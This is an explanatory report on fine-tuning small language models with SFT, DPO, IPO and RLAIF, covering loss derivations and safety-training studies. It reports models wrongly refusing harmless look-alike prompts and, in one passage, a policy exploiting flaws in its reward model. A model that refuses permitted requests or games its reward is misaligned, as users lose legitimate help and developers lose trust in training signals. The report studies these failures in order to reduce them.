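# DPO, IPO, RLAIF and supervised fine-tuning compared in small language models

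## What is being compared, and in which models

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimisation (DPO), identity preference optimisation (IPO) and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) are methods to further train a language model that has already learned from a large body of general text. Developers use them to turn a program that continues text into one that answers questions helpfully and refuses harmful requests. SFT trains the model to reproduce good answers. DPO and IPO train it on pairs of answers, one better than the other, and differ in the formula that converts each pair into a change in the model. RLAIF uses another AI model, instead of people, to judge answers.

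Small language models have at most a few billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and can run on a laptop or a phone. The largest models have several hundred billion parameters.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and log-probabilities

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the parameters until the tokens of a very large corpus become as probable as possible. The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it:

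$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A product of hundreds of fractions is awkward, so researchers take its logarithm, which turns the product into a sum. This log-probability is zero for an answer that is certain and grows more negative as the answer becomes less likely. The letter $\pi$ stands for "policy", the reinforcement learning term for a rule that maps a situation to a probability distribution over actions. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2026) treats the language model as such a rule, and "policy" is the usual name for the model under training.

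A pretrained model does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?", which a pretrained model might follow with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a much smaller and more selective set of texts, so that an answer naming Paris becomes the likely continuation. The network's structure stays the same. Developers can update every weight or use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves a lot of memory by freezing the original weights and training small matrices added to them.

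Researchers disagree about how much fine-tuning adds. According to the "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and fine-tuning only selects the format and style of its replies. Lambert thinks this is too strong, because pretrained models trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems learn to write long chains of reasoning and then score higher on a range of reasoning tests. He accepts a weaker version for light training recipes, where fine-tuning mostly draws out abilities the model already gained in pretraining. Most small-model experiments use light recipes, and a small model has fewer abilities to draw out.

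### Preference pairs and the reference model

A preference pair consists of one prompt and two answers, one marked as preferred ($y^+$) and the other as rejected ($y^-$). For example, the prompt might ask how to break into a stranger's email account, and one answer might refuse while the other gives instructions. A developer who wants the model to refuse marks the refusal as preferred.

Training on such pairs needs a fixed point from which to measure change. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, serves as that point: it is a frozen copy of the model as it stood before preference training began. In methods that learn from a fixed set of pairs it is normally the model that SFT produced, as *BPO* (2024), a paper on preference training, notes. Let the reference model give the refusal a log-probability of −20 and the compliant answer −18. Both are minute in absolute terms, about two and fifteen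 chances in a billion, since any exact wording competes with countless others. The difference between them is what counts. It comes to 2, and $e^2$ is about 7.4, so the compliant answer is about 7.4 times likelier than the refusal. (These figures concern two exact strings of text. They do not settle how often the model refuses, because it could refuse or comply in many other words.)

The margin records how far training has moved the policy towards the preferred answer:

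$$m = \log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}$$

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so the margin starts at zero. In the email example, the refusal's log-probability starts 2 below the harmful answer's, so the refusal becomes likelier only once the margin passes 2. At a margin of 4 the odds are exactly reversed, and the refusal is 7.4 times likelier than the harmful answer. A positive margin therefore means only that the policy favours the refusal more than the reference model does, and it may still favour the harmful answer overall.

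### The older pipeline

DPO, IPO and RLAIF descend from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose standard form dates from InstructGPT, which OpenAI described in 2022. SFT came from separate, earlier work on training models to follow instructions, and it is the first step of RLHF. According to Lambert, OpenAI first used SFT to train the model on roughly 10,000 examples of good answers. It then collected human comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts and trained a reward model on them. Finally, it used reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts to raise the reward model's scores for the fine-tuned model's answers.

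The reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$, for a prompt and an answer. People supply comparisons and not scores, so something has to connect the two. The Bradley-Terry model does this by assuming that the chance of preferring one answer is a logistic function of the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

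If the reward model scores the refusal at 1 and the instructions at −1, the difference is 2 and the predicted chance that a person prefers the refusal is about 88%. Adding ten points to both scores wouldn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference. To fit the reward model, developers minimise the loss $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ averaged over all the pairs. The loss for a pair is about 0.13 if the model scores the preferred response 2 points above the other and about 2.13 if it scores it 2 points below, so wrongly ranked pairs have the most influence on the fit.

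The assumption is convenient but often false. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point out that people can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. Annotators also differ, and pairwise comparisons alone cannot reveal which kinds of annotator produced them. This matters for refusals. If half the annotators would refuse a borderline request and half would answer it, the fitted scores are close together, just as if every annotator were indifferent.

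In the third step the policy writes an answer to each prompt, the reward model scores it, and a learning algorithm, most often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score applies to the answer as a whole and not to single tokens. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

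where $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over answers that the policy itself produces, and it is zero when the two distributions agree. The constant $\beta$ sets the price of moving away. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of the refusal from −20 to −15. Each time the policy produces that refusal, the penalty takes $5\beta$ off its reward, which is half a point if $\beta$ is 0.1.

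The penalty is needed partly because the reward model only approximates human judgement. Srivastava and Aggarwal explain that without the penalty, a policy can drift into incoherent text that exploits flaws in the reward model. The penalty would still be needed with a perfect reward model. Raheja and Pochhi show that without it, the best policy loses all variety because it puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer to each prompt.

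This pipeline is demanding because PPO needs careful tuning and uses several models at once: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and usually another network that predicts future reward. SFT on its own stops after the first step. DPO and IPO keep the preference pairs and the reference model, but they apply a loss directly to the pairs, so they need no separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

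### Loss, label source and sampling

SFT, DPO and IPO each refer to a loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce. RLAIF refers instead to the source of the preferences, an AI labeller, which is a model that judges which of two answers is better. Anthropic introduced the term in its work on constitutional AI, in which the labeller judges answers against written principles.

Developers can train with the DPO or IPO loss on pairs judged by an AI labeller, and they usually do. Lambert reports that most of the popular data sets for DPO and related methods are synthetic: a strong model rates other models' answers, and the ratings determine which answer counts as preferred. Many results published under the name of DPO therefore already rely on AI feedback, so a comparison of "RLAIF" with "DPO" may be comparing two ways of using it.

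Preference training can be offline or online. Offline training uses pairs collected beforehand, often from other models. In online training, the policy generates new answers as it learns, and a labeller or reward model judges them. DPO and IPO began as offline methods, but *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) also ran both losses online, with a trained preference model judging the new answers. RLAIF in its original form uses AI comparisons instead of human ones to fit a reward model. *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data* (2024) lists a shorter version, direct RLAIF, in which a language model scores each new answer and the reward is that score minus the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

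| Recipe | Label source | Loss | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People or a stronger model supply good answers; no pairs | Negative log-probability of the good answer | Offline |
| RLHF | People | Bradley-Terry loss for the reward model, then KL-penalised reward | Comparisons collected first, then online |
| RLAIF, original form | AI labeller | As for RLHF | Comparisons collected first, then online |
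| Direct RLAIF | AI labeller, scoring single answers | KL-penalised reward | Online |
| Standard DPO | People or AI labeller | DPO | Offline |
| Standard IPO | People or AI labeller | IPO | Offline |
| Online DPO or IPO with AI feedback | AI labeller | DPO or IPO | Online |

Sampling has its own column because a fixed set of pairs may not contain the kind of answer the policy learns to give. If every rejected answer in the email example is a blunt list of instructions, and the policy learns to apologise first and then help anyway, no pair directly covers the new behaviour. Raheja and Pochhi cite a formal version of this point, which is that offline methods such as DPO and IPO are guaranteed to reach the best policy only if the data cover the answers of every policy that training might pass through, whereas online reinforcement learning only needs the data to cover the best policy's answers.

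A fair comparison changes one factor and holds the others fixed. To measure the effect of AI labels, for example, a researcher could have people and an AI labeller judge the same answer pairs, then train once on each set of labels with the same loss. An experiment that compares offline DPO on human labels with online reinforcement learning on AI labels changes the answers, the labeller and the loss together, so researchers can't tell which change produced the difference.

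Two methods can use the same label source and both run offline, yet differ in other ways that confound the comparison. Pant (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO*, trained Meta's 350-million-parameter OPT-350M with each method on Anthropic's public collection of helpful and harmless dialogues. SFT used the preferred answers and DPO used the full pairs, so the labels came from the same source, and both runs were offline. But SFT made two passes over the data, while DPO made only one, with LoRA, which trains only small added matrices, because memory was limited. A gap between the two models could therefore come from the loss, the amount of training or the use of LoRA.

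### What counts as small

There is no agreed size below which a language model counts as small. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of building a language model into a mobile game, sets the threshold at 3 billion parameters. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (2026) cites a survey of small models from 100 million to 5 billion parameters, while *Edge Deployment of Small Language Models* (2025) includes models of 8 and 14 billion. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls a model small if it fits on consumer, mobile or similar hardware, and gives no parameter count.

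In this report, "small" means up to about 4 billion parameters, a limit based on what hardware can run. At one byte per parameter, a common level of compression, a model of 4 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes of memory and one of 70 billion about 70. *Bridging the Digital Divide* (2025) finds that practical use on devices is largely limited to models of up to about 4 billion parameters, and that above this size very few combinations of model and device produce more than ten tokens a second. This range includes older research models such as GPT-2 and OPT-350M, and newer ones built for devices, including Llama 3.2 at 1 and 3 billion, the smaller Qwen3 and Gemma models, and Phi-4 Mini at 3.8 billion. Evidence from models of 7 to 11 billion is used only where nobody has studied smaller ones, and the size is always stated.

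One reason to study small models separately is that experiments on them are cheap enough for a student to repeat. Pant trained and compared four versions of OPT-350M on Google Colab, a service that rents out single graphics processors. Another reason is how people use these models. *On-device System of Compositional Multi-tasking in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that models of 1 to 3 billion parameters let a phone process private messages without sending them to a server, which also saves the provider the cost of running one. Running the model on the phone also removes any safety filter on the server, so more depends on how the model itself behaves. Pant adds that start-ups and student groups release fine-tuned small models, and sometimes untuned ones, directly to users.

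The third reason applies to RLAIF in particular. An AI labeller has to compare two answers and return a verdict in a form that a program can use, and a small model may not manage this for its own answers. The evidence is indirect. *Less Is More* found that small models asked for short, structured output added stray formatting, translated the field names, stopped midway or filled a valid form with wrong content, but the task was writing hints for a word game, which is quite different from judging whether a refusal is appropriate. Still, Lambert notes that language models in general are inconsistent judges and tend to favour their own answers, and there is little reason to expect small ones to do better. The obvious remedy is to use a larger labeller, but the small model's behaviour then depends partly on the larger model's preferences, so a result for "RLAIF in a small model" is hard to interpret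 without the labeller's name and size.

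## Supervised fine-tuning on good answers alone

SFT trains on one good answer per prompt, with no rejected answer beside it.

### The loss and one gradient step

The loss is cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the good answer, summed over its tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y^+_t\mid x,y^+_{<t})\right]$$

Some versions, including the one in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), divide the sum by the number of tokens. In the email example, the refusal has a log-probability of −20, so it contributes 20 to the loss without this division.

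A single token shows what training does with that number. The network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit, and a function known as the softmax converts the logits $z$ into probabilities. The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit of a token $v$ is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_t}{\partial z_v} = \pi(v\mid x,y^+_{<t}) - \mathbf{1}[v=y^+_t]$$

where the last term is 1 for the token in the good answer and 0 for all others. Training moves against the gradient, so it raises the logit of the correct token and lowers every other logit in proportion to that token's current probability. Suppose the refusal begins with "Sorry", and the model gives "Sorry" a probability of 20%, "Sure" 50% and "That" 30%. A step of size 1 on the logits changes these to about 46%, 31% and 23%. "Sure" loses the most only because it was the likeliest. "That" might have opened an equally good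 refusal ("That would be illegal"), and it falls as well.

This calculation doesn't use the harmful answer, so the gradient would be the same if the developer had never seen one. The step lowers the probability of the harmful answer's first word, along with that of thousands of other words, but doesn't directly update its later words.

### Why rejected answers can rise too

The example above lets each logit move freely. In a real network the same parameters produce all of them, so a step on one answer also shifts others. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, break this influence down step by step. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, apply the approach to refusals, using an approximation for the first token of the answer:

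$$\Delta \log \pi(\cdot\mid x') \approx -\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

The model trains on prompt $x$ with answer $y$, and $x'$ is another prompt. $\mathcal{G}$ is the gradient from the previous formula, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\mathcal{A}$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The important term is $\mathcal{K}$, which measures how much a parameter change that alters the output for $x$ also alters the output for $x'$. If $\mathcal{K}$ is near zero, training on $x$ barely changes the output for $x'$.

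The same coupling exists between two answers to one prompt. In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) fine-tuned OPT-350M on only the preferred answers in HH-RLHF, the Anthropic dataset that Pant also used, and tracked the log-probabilities of both the preferred and rejected answers. Both rose together, and the rejected answers sometimes became more likely than the preferred ones. Hong and colleagues attribute this to the cross-entropy loss, which doesn't penalize rejected answers. The missing penalty explains why nothing stopped the rise, but the rise itself probably happened because both answers are replies in the same dialogue, and a model that gets better at dialogue assigns both a higher probability.

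In the email example, SFT might raise the log-probability of the refusal from −20 to −15 and that of the harmful answer from −18 to −13. The loss would fall by 5, but the margin would still be zero and the harmful answer would still be 7.4 times likelier than the refusal. The harmful answer could instead become less likely, because a blunt list of instructions has less in common with a refusal than two chatty replies have with each other. The training loss doesn't show which happened.

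### How SFT fails

SFT teaches whatever the demonstrations contain, including mistakes. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, quote an HH-RLHF dialogue in which a user asks whether to rob a convenience store in the morning or at night, and the assistant replies that it is "not familiar with stealing convenience store items". They also tested MPT-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter model whose training mix included HH-RLHF, and found that it often responded to harmful requests by claiming not to understand them. Such replies are common in HH-RLHF. Anthropic collected the data for reward models and advises against training dialogue agents on it. Pant ran SFT on it anyway, as did Hong and colleagues, so poor SFT results in their experiments may be due more to the answers than to the method.

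Bad safety data can make a model less safe. *DataRx* (2026) mixed safety examples into the mathematics fine-tuning of two models that already had safety training, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Adding more examples from BeaverTails, a noisier source, reduced the models' safety. A few examples from another collection, Aegis, made them much safer, but adding more sometimes reversed part of the gain, possibly because the selected examples covered too few kinds of risk.

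Fine-tuning examples can fail to cover the same requests in a different grammatical form. Bianchi and colleagues trained one set of models to refuse questions such as "How do I break into a house?" and another to refuse the same requests phrased as instructions, such as "Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house". The models trained only on questions complied with harmful instructions more often than those trained on instructions.

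SFT also has no way to express that one bad answer is worse than another. This is easiest to see by writing its gradient for one example as an average over the policy's own answers:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^+]}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

The SFT gradient is a reinforcement learning gradient with a reward of 1 for the exact demonstration and 0 for everything else, divided by the answer's probability. A refusal in different words gets the same zero reward as working instructions for the break-in. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, argue that this implicit reward limits how well SFT generalises. Dividing by a very small probability also gives unlikely demonstrations a huge weight, so they multiply each token's loss by that token's probability. This change makes the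 updates steadier and beat standard SFT on several difficult benchmarks, but the training signal still contains no information about which wrong answers are worse.

The last failure is refusal triggered by surface cues. "How to kill a python process" is a harmless programming question that resembles a request for violence. Lu and colleagues measured $\mathcal{K}$ between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes throughout safety training. It stayed high and roughly constant, so every refusal the model learned for a harmful prompt carried over to the look-alikes. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the probability of refusing even an ordinary prompt reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training.

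The wording of refusals in the training data affects how often a model refuses harmless prompts. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B on safety answers that contained only a refusal statement, only the reasons for refusing, or both. With statements alone, the model answered 48% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which resemble harmful ones, after 256 safety examples and 24% after 1,024. With reasons alone, it answered 71% after either number of examples and complied with no more than 6% of harmful requests. A stock phrase is the same for every harmful prompt, so the model can learn it without learning what makes a request harmful.

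### How much safety data is enough?

In an early study of how many good answers SFT needs, Bianchi and colleagues took 2,000 hostile questions from an Anthropic data set, rewrote them as instructions, and had GPT-3.5-turbo write safe answers, most of which were refusals. (Good answers for SFT often come from a stronger model in this way, which makes SFT an alternative to AI labelling.) They then added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public data set, and used LoRA to fine-tune LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and a Falcon model with 7 billion.

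Without safety examples, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model gave unsafe responses to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions that the researchers checked by hand. Harmfulness began to fall with 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. The often repeated figure of 3%, or a few hundred demonstrations, comes from this result. Scores on general benchmarks hardly changed. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the model scored 77.2% with no safety examples and 77.1% with 2,000.

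With 2,000 safety examples, about 9% of the training mix, the model also refused more than half of 50 harmless XSTest prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?". Bianchi and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few such prompts with helpful answers. They left open whether the number of safety examples needed depends on model size, and their smallest model had 7 billion parameters.

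Lu and colleagues repeated the recipe with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, alongside Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B. They trained each on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals (about 5% of the mix), then tested it on 938 harmful prompts. The two larger models responded safely to 95% and 93% of these, and the small model to only 72%. The small model also rejected 27% of the harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 34% and 21% for the larger two, so it was worse at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones rather than less likely to refuse in general. Size may not fully explain the difference, because the small model was trained for three passes over the data and the others for four.

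They also tested the suspicion about look-alikes by adding XSTest's harmless prompts to the training data. The 1.5-billion-parameter model then answered 75% of them, up from 73%, a small gain given that it had trained on those prompts. A separate stage before SFT, which trained the model to push its internal representations of harmful and look-alike prompts apart, worked better. On OR-Bench, a set of look-alikes that the model had not trained on, the share answered rose from 72% to 83%. The share of harmful prompts that got safe responses also rose, from 72% to 81%.

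Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, approached the question from the other side. Their 1.72-billion-parameter Portuguese model had already been through SFT on 291,223 general examples and refused only 1–3% of harmful requests. They added a second SFT stage modelled on *AnswerCarefully* (Suzuki, Katsumata and colleagues, 2025), a Japanese set of 1,800 sensitive questions with reference answers. The stage always contained 1,539 refusals and 280 helpful answers to harmless requests, and the researchers varied how much general data they mixed in:

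| General data in the second stage | Refusals in the second stage | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 76% | 16 of 16 | 11 of 34 |
| 40% | 51% | 15 of 16 | 3 of 34 |
| 50% | 42% | 14 of 16 | 2 of 34 |
| 60% | 34% | 15 of 16 | 4 of 34 |

General data greatly reduced wrongful refusals with little loss of safety. The smaller differences between mixes are uncertain, because the rise at 60% amounts to two prompts and Menezes and colleagues trained each mix only once. They chose a model with 48% general data from an earlier series of runs. In a larger test, it refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 harmless ones.

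Refusals made up about 44% of the second-stage data for that model, far more than 3%, but only about half a percent of the SFT data across both stages. Because the percentage depends so heavily on which stages are counted, the number of refusals is easier to compare, with 500 to 1,000 in the early study and about 1,500 here.

The small-model results confirm the main finding that hundreds of refusals, or one to two thousand, can change behaviour sharply, and that including too little ordinary data with them causes wrongful refusals. They don't confirm 3% as a general rule, since a slightly larger share at 1.5 billion parameters left more than a quarter of harmful prompts without a safe response. Neither study varied only the number of refusals in a small model, which would be necessary to find the right number.

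### Why SFT comes before DPO and IPO

SFT normally produces the reference model, and the DPO and IPO losses both limit how far the policy moves from it. A raw pretrained model would be a poor reference because it does not reliably answer questions, and a policy kept close to it would share some of that unreliability.

SFT also makes the model more likely to write answers like those in the preference pairs. If a pretrained model would rarely respond to the email request with either a refusal or a set of instructions, preference training can widen the margin between the two while the model goes on writing something else. After SFT on the preferred answers, refusals of that kind are among the responses the model would normally give. Hong and colleagues observed that SFT makes the rejected answers more likely too, which helps here because the preference loss then acts on mistakes the model might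 make.

Hong and colleagues ran DPO in the usual order, after one pass of SFT on the preferred answers. Their alternative, ORPO, drops the separate SFT stage and the reference model. It keeps the SFT loss and adds a penalty when the rejected answer is too likely relative to the preferred one.

General SFT may not prepare a model well enough for DPO to teach it to refuse. Before adding their refusal stage, Menezes and colleagues tried DPO on the model that refused 1–3% of harmful requests. They used about 28,400 pairs of harmless and harmful answers, and the model did not become safer. One failed run could have other causes, such as the choice of pairs, but it fits the idea that DPO has too few refusals to reinforce when the model almost never refuses.

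## Direct preference optimisation (DPO)

Unlike SFT, DPO also trains on rejected answers. Its loss falls only when the model raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) derives this loss from the KL-penalised objective of RLHF and shows that, under certain assumptions, minimising the loss gives the same policy as RLHF.

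### From the reward to the loss

Suppose a developer knew the reward $r(x,y)$ of every answer. For one prompt, the RLHF objective is the average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$ over the policy's own answers. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns this into a quantity to minimise:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

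Now define a distribution that reweights the reference model's answers by their reward:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y'\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y')/\beta}$$

The normalising constant $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$, where the second term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are equal, so the best policy is $\pi^*$.

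With $\beta = 0.1$, a small difference in reward has a large effect. If one answer's reward is 0.6 higher than another's, its relative odds are multiplied by $e^{6}$, about 400. In the email example, the harmful answer starts out 7.4 times as likely as the refusal. If the refusal has a reward 0.6 higher, the best policy makes it about 55 times as likely as the harmful answer.

Nobody can compute $\pi^*$ this way for a language model, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Answers of just 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 give about $10^{94}$ terms. Rafailov and colleagues avoid the sum by solving the formula for the reward:

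$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log Z(x) + \log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so it cancels:

$$P(y^+\succ y^-\mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

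The expression in brackets is $\beta$ times the margin of the best policy. The last step puts the trainable policy $\pi$ in place of $\pi^*$ and fits it to the labels, just as a developer would fit a reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta m)\big]$$

Here $m$ is the margin defined earlier. The policy also serves as a reward model, with the implicit reward $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this form can represent any preferences that a Bradley-Terry reward can. Two rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy, and each set of rewards related in this way contains exactly one with the log-ratio form.

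The proof requires the reference model to give every answer a probability above zero. Language models do, but Raheja and Pochhi warn that the implicit reward is poorly calibrated where that probability is very small. The derivation also assumes that the answers in the pairs came from the reference model, but public data sets usually contain another model's answers. Rafailov and colleagues reduce this mismatch by first running SFT on the preferred answers and using the resulting model as the reference.

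### What one training step does

At the start of training, every margin is 0, so every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, or 0.693, whichever response is more likely under the reference model. The email pair has the same initial loss as a pair where the refusal is already much more likely, because the loss depends only on how the two responses' relative likelihood has changed from the reference model.

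The gradient of the loss is

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\beta\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi(y^+\mid x) - \nabla\log\pi(y^-\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The difference in the inner brackets sets the direction of the gradient. A step against the gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, although the shared parameters can change this outcome, as in SFT. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ is a weight between 0 and 1, equal to the probability of the wrong ordering under the implicit reward, so pairs that this reward ranks wrongly get the most weight.

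Suppose training moves the refusal from −20 to −22 and the harmful answer from −18 to −26. The margin is then $(-22+20)-(-26+18) = 6$. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\beta m$ is 0.6 and the loss has fallen to about 0.44. The refusal is now about 55 times likelier than the harmful answer, which is exactly the best policy from the earlier example with a reward difference of 0.6. Yet the weight has dropped only from 0.5 to 0.35, and the gradient still widens the margin. (The refusal itself has also become less likely, which Lambert reports is common in DPO.)

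The weight makes updates smaller on easy pairs and also helps keep the model stable. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate when trained with a simpler version that lacked the weight. Without it, training keeps pushing down the rejected answer's log-probability just as strongly after the policy has practically stopped producing that answer, and a log-probability has no lower limit.

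The same weight makes wrong labels more harmful. *ROPO* (2024), a paper on preference training with noisy labels, notes that a pair's weight grows the more the implicit reward contradicts its label. A mislabelled pair can therefore get as much weight as a correctly labelled pair that the policy still ranks wrongly. If the policy has learned to refuse requests like the email one, with $\beta m$ at 2.2, a correctly labelled pair of this kind has a weight of 0.1. If an annotator reversed the label, the weight is 0.9.

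### Why one-sided labels remove the limit

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective should keep the policy near the reference model. Whether it does so in DPO depends on how much the labellers disagree. If a fraction $p$ of them prefers the refusal, the average loss for the pair is

$$\ell(m) = -\,p\log\sigma(\beta m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\beta m)$$

Its derivative is $\beta(\sigma(\beta m) - p)$, which is zero when

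$$m = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The logarithm is the logit of $p$. It is zero for an evenly split vote and grows without limit as the vote becomes unanimous:

| Labellers who prefer the refusal | Best margin, $\beta = 0.1$ | Best margin, $\beta = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 2.8 |
| 90% | 22.0 | 4.4 |
| 99% | 46.0 | 9.2 |
| 100% | infinite | infinite |

Moving from 90% to 99% agreement widens the best margin slightly more than moving from 50% to 90%. At 100%, no finite margin is large enough, whatever the value of $\beta$. The restraint that $\beta$ places on the model therefore weakens as preferences become more one-sided. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified this as the central weakness of DPO.

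Unanimous preferences may be rare, but small samples often look unanimous, so the restraint fails when a comparison has very few labels. If 80% of all labellers would prefer the refusal, three chosen at random will all choose it about half the time. A single labeller's vote is always unanimous, and one time in five it goes against the majority.

Such data are normal in practice. In *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization*, Hu, He and Wipf (2024) note that some public preference sets, including Anthropic's, have one pair of answers per prompt and one label per pair. They show that the policy that minimises the DPO loss on such data does not depend on the reference model or $\beta$. Synthetic data can also be one-sided by design. According to Lambert, the developers of SmolLM 3 (3 billion parameters) and Olmo 3 took the preferred answers from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from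 Qwen3 0.6B. The larger model's answer is always preferred, so the data contain no disagreement that could limit the margin.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues demonstrated the effect in a toy problem with three possible answers and no prompt. The policy consisted of three adjustable numbers, and the data ranked the answers from best to worst, with one label for each pair. They trained for 18,000 steps and repeated each run with 10 random seeds. DPO put all the probability on the top answer at every strength of regularisation they tried. They also report that DPO pushes the probability of an answer that never wins towards zero. They consider this more worrying in practice, because when there are many possible answers and little data, many answers appear in only one comparison and may lose it by chance.

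In a language model, unlike the toy problem, pairs share parameters. If two similar requests have opposite labels, the model can't widen both margins unless it learns to distinguish the requests, so conflicting labels on similar pairs can partly substitute for conflicting labels on the same pair. This should limit the margins more in a small model, which has fewer parameters for memorising individual pairs, although even 350 million parameters are a lot for a few thousand pairs.

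Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF usually avoids this failure, even though it starts from the same labels and the same Bradley-Terry assumption, because developers regularise the reward model and never fit it perfectly. The reward differences therefore stay finite, and the KL penalty can still balance them. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection. IPO, their proposed remedy, replaces the logistic loss with one that has a finite target margin even for unanimous labels.

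### What limits the margin in practice

No real training run reaches an infinite margin, partly because the weight shrinks as the margin grows, to about 0.1 at a margin of 22 and 0.01 at 46 (with $\beta = 0.1$). Under plain gradient descent, if each step's effect on the margin depended only on this weight, a pair that took 100 steps to reach a margin of 6 would need about 700 to reach 22 and about 7,200 to reach 46. Optimisers such as RMSprop and Adam reduce this slowdown because they enlarge the steps when gradients become small.

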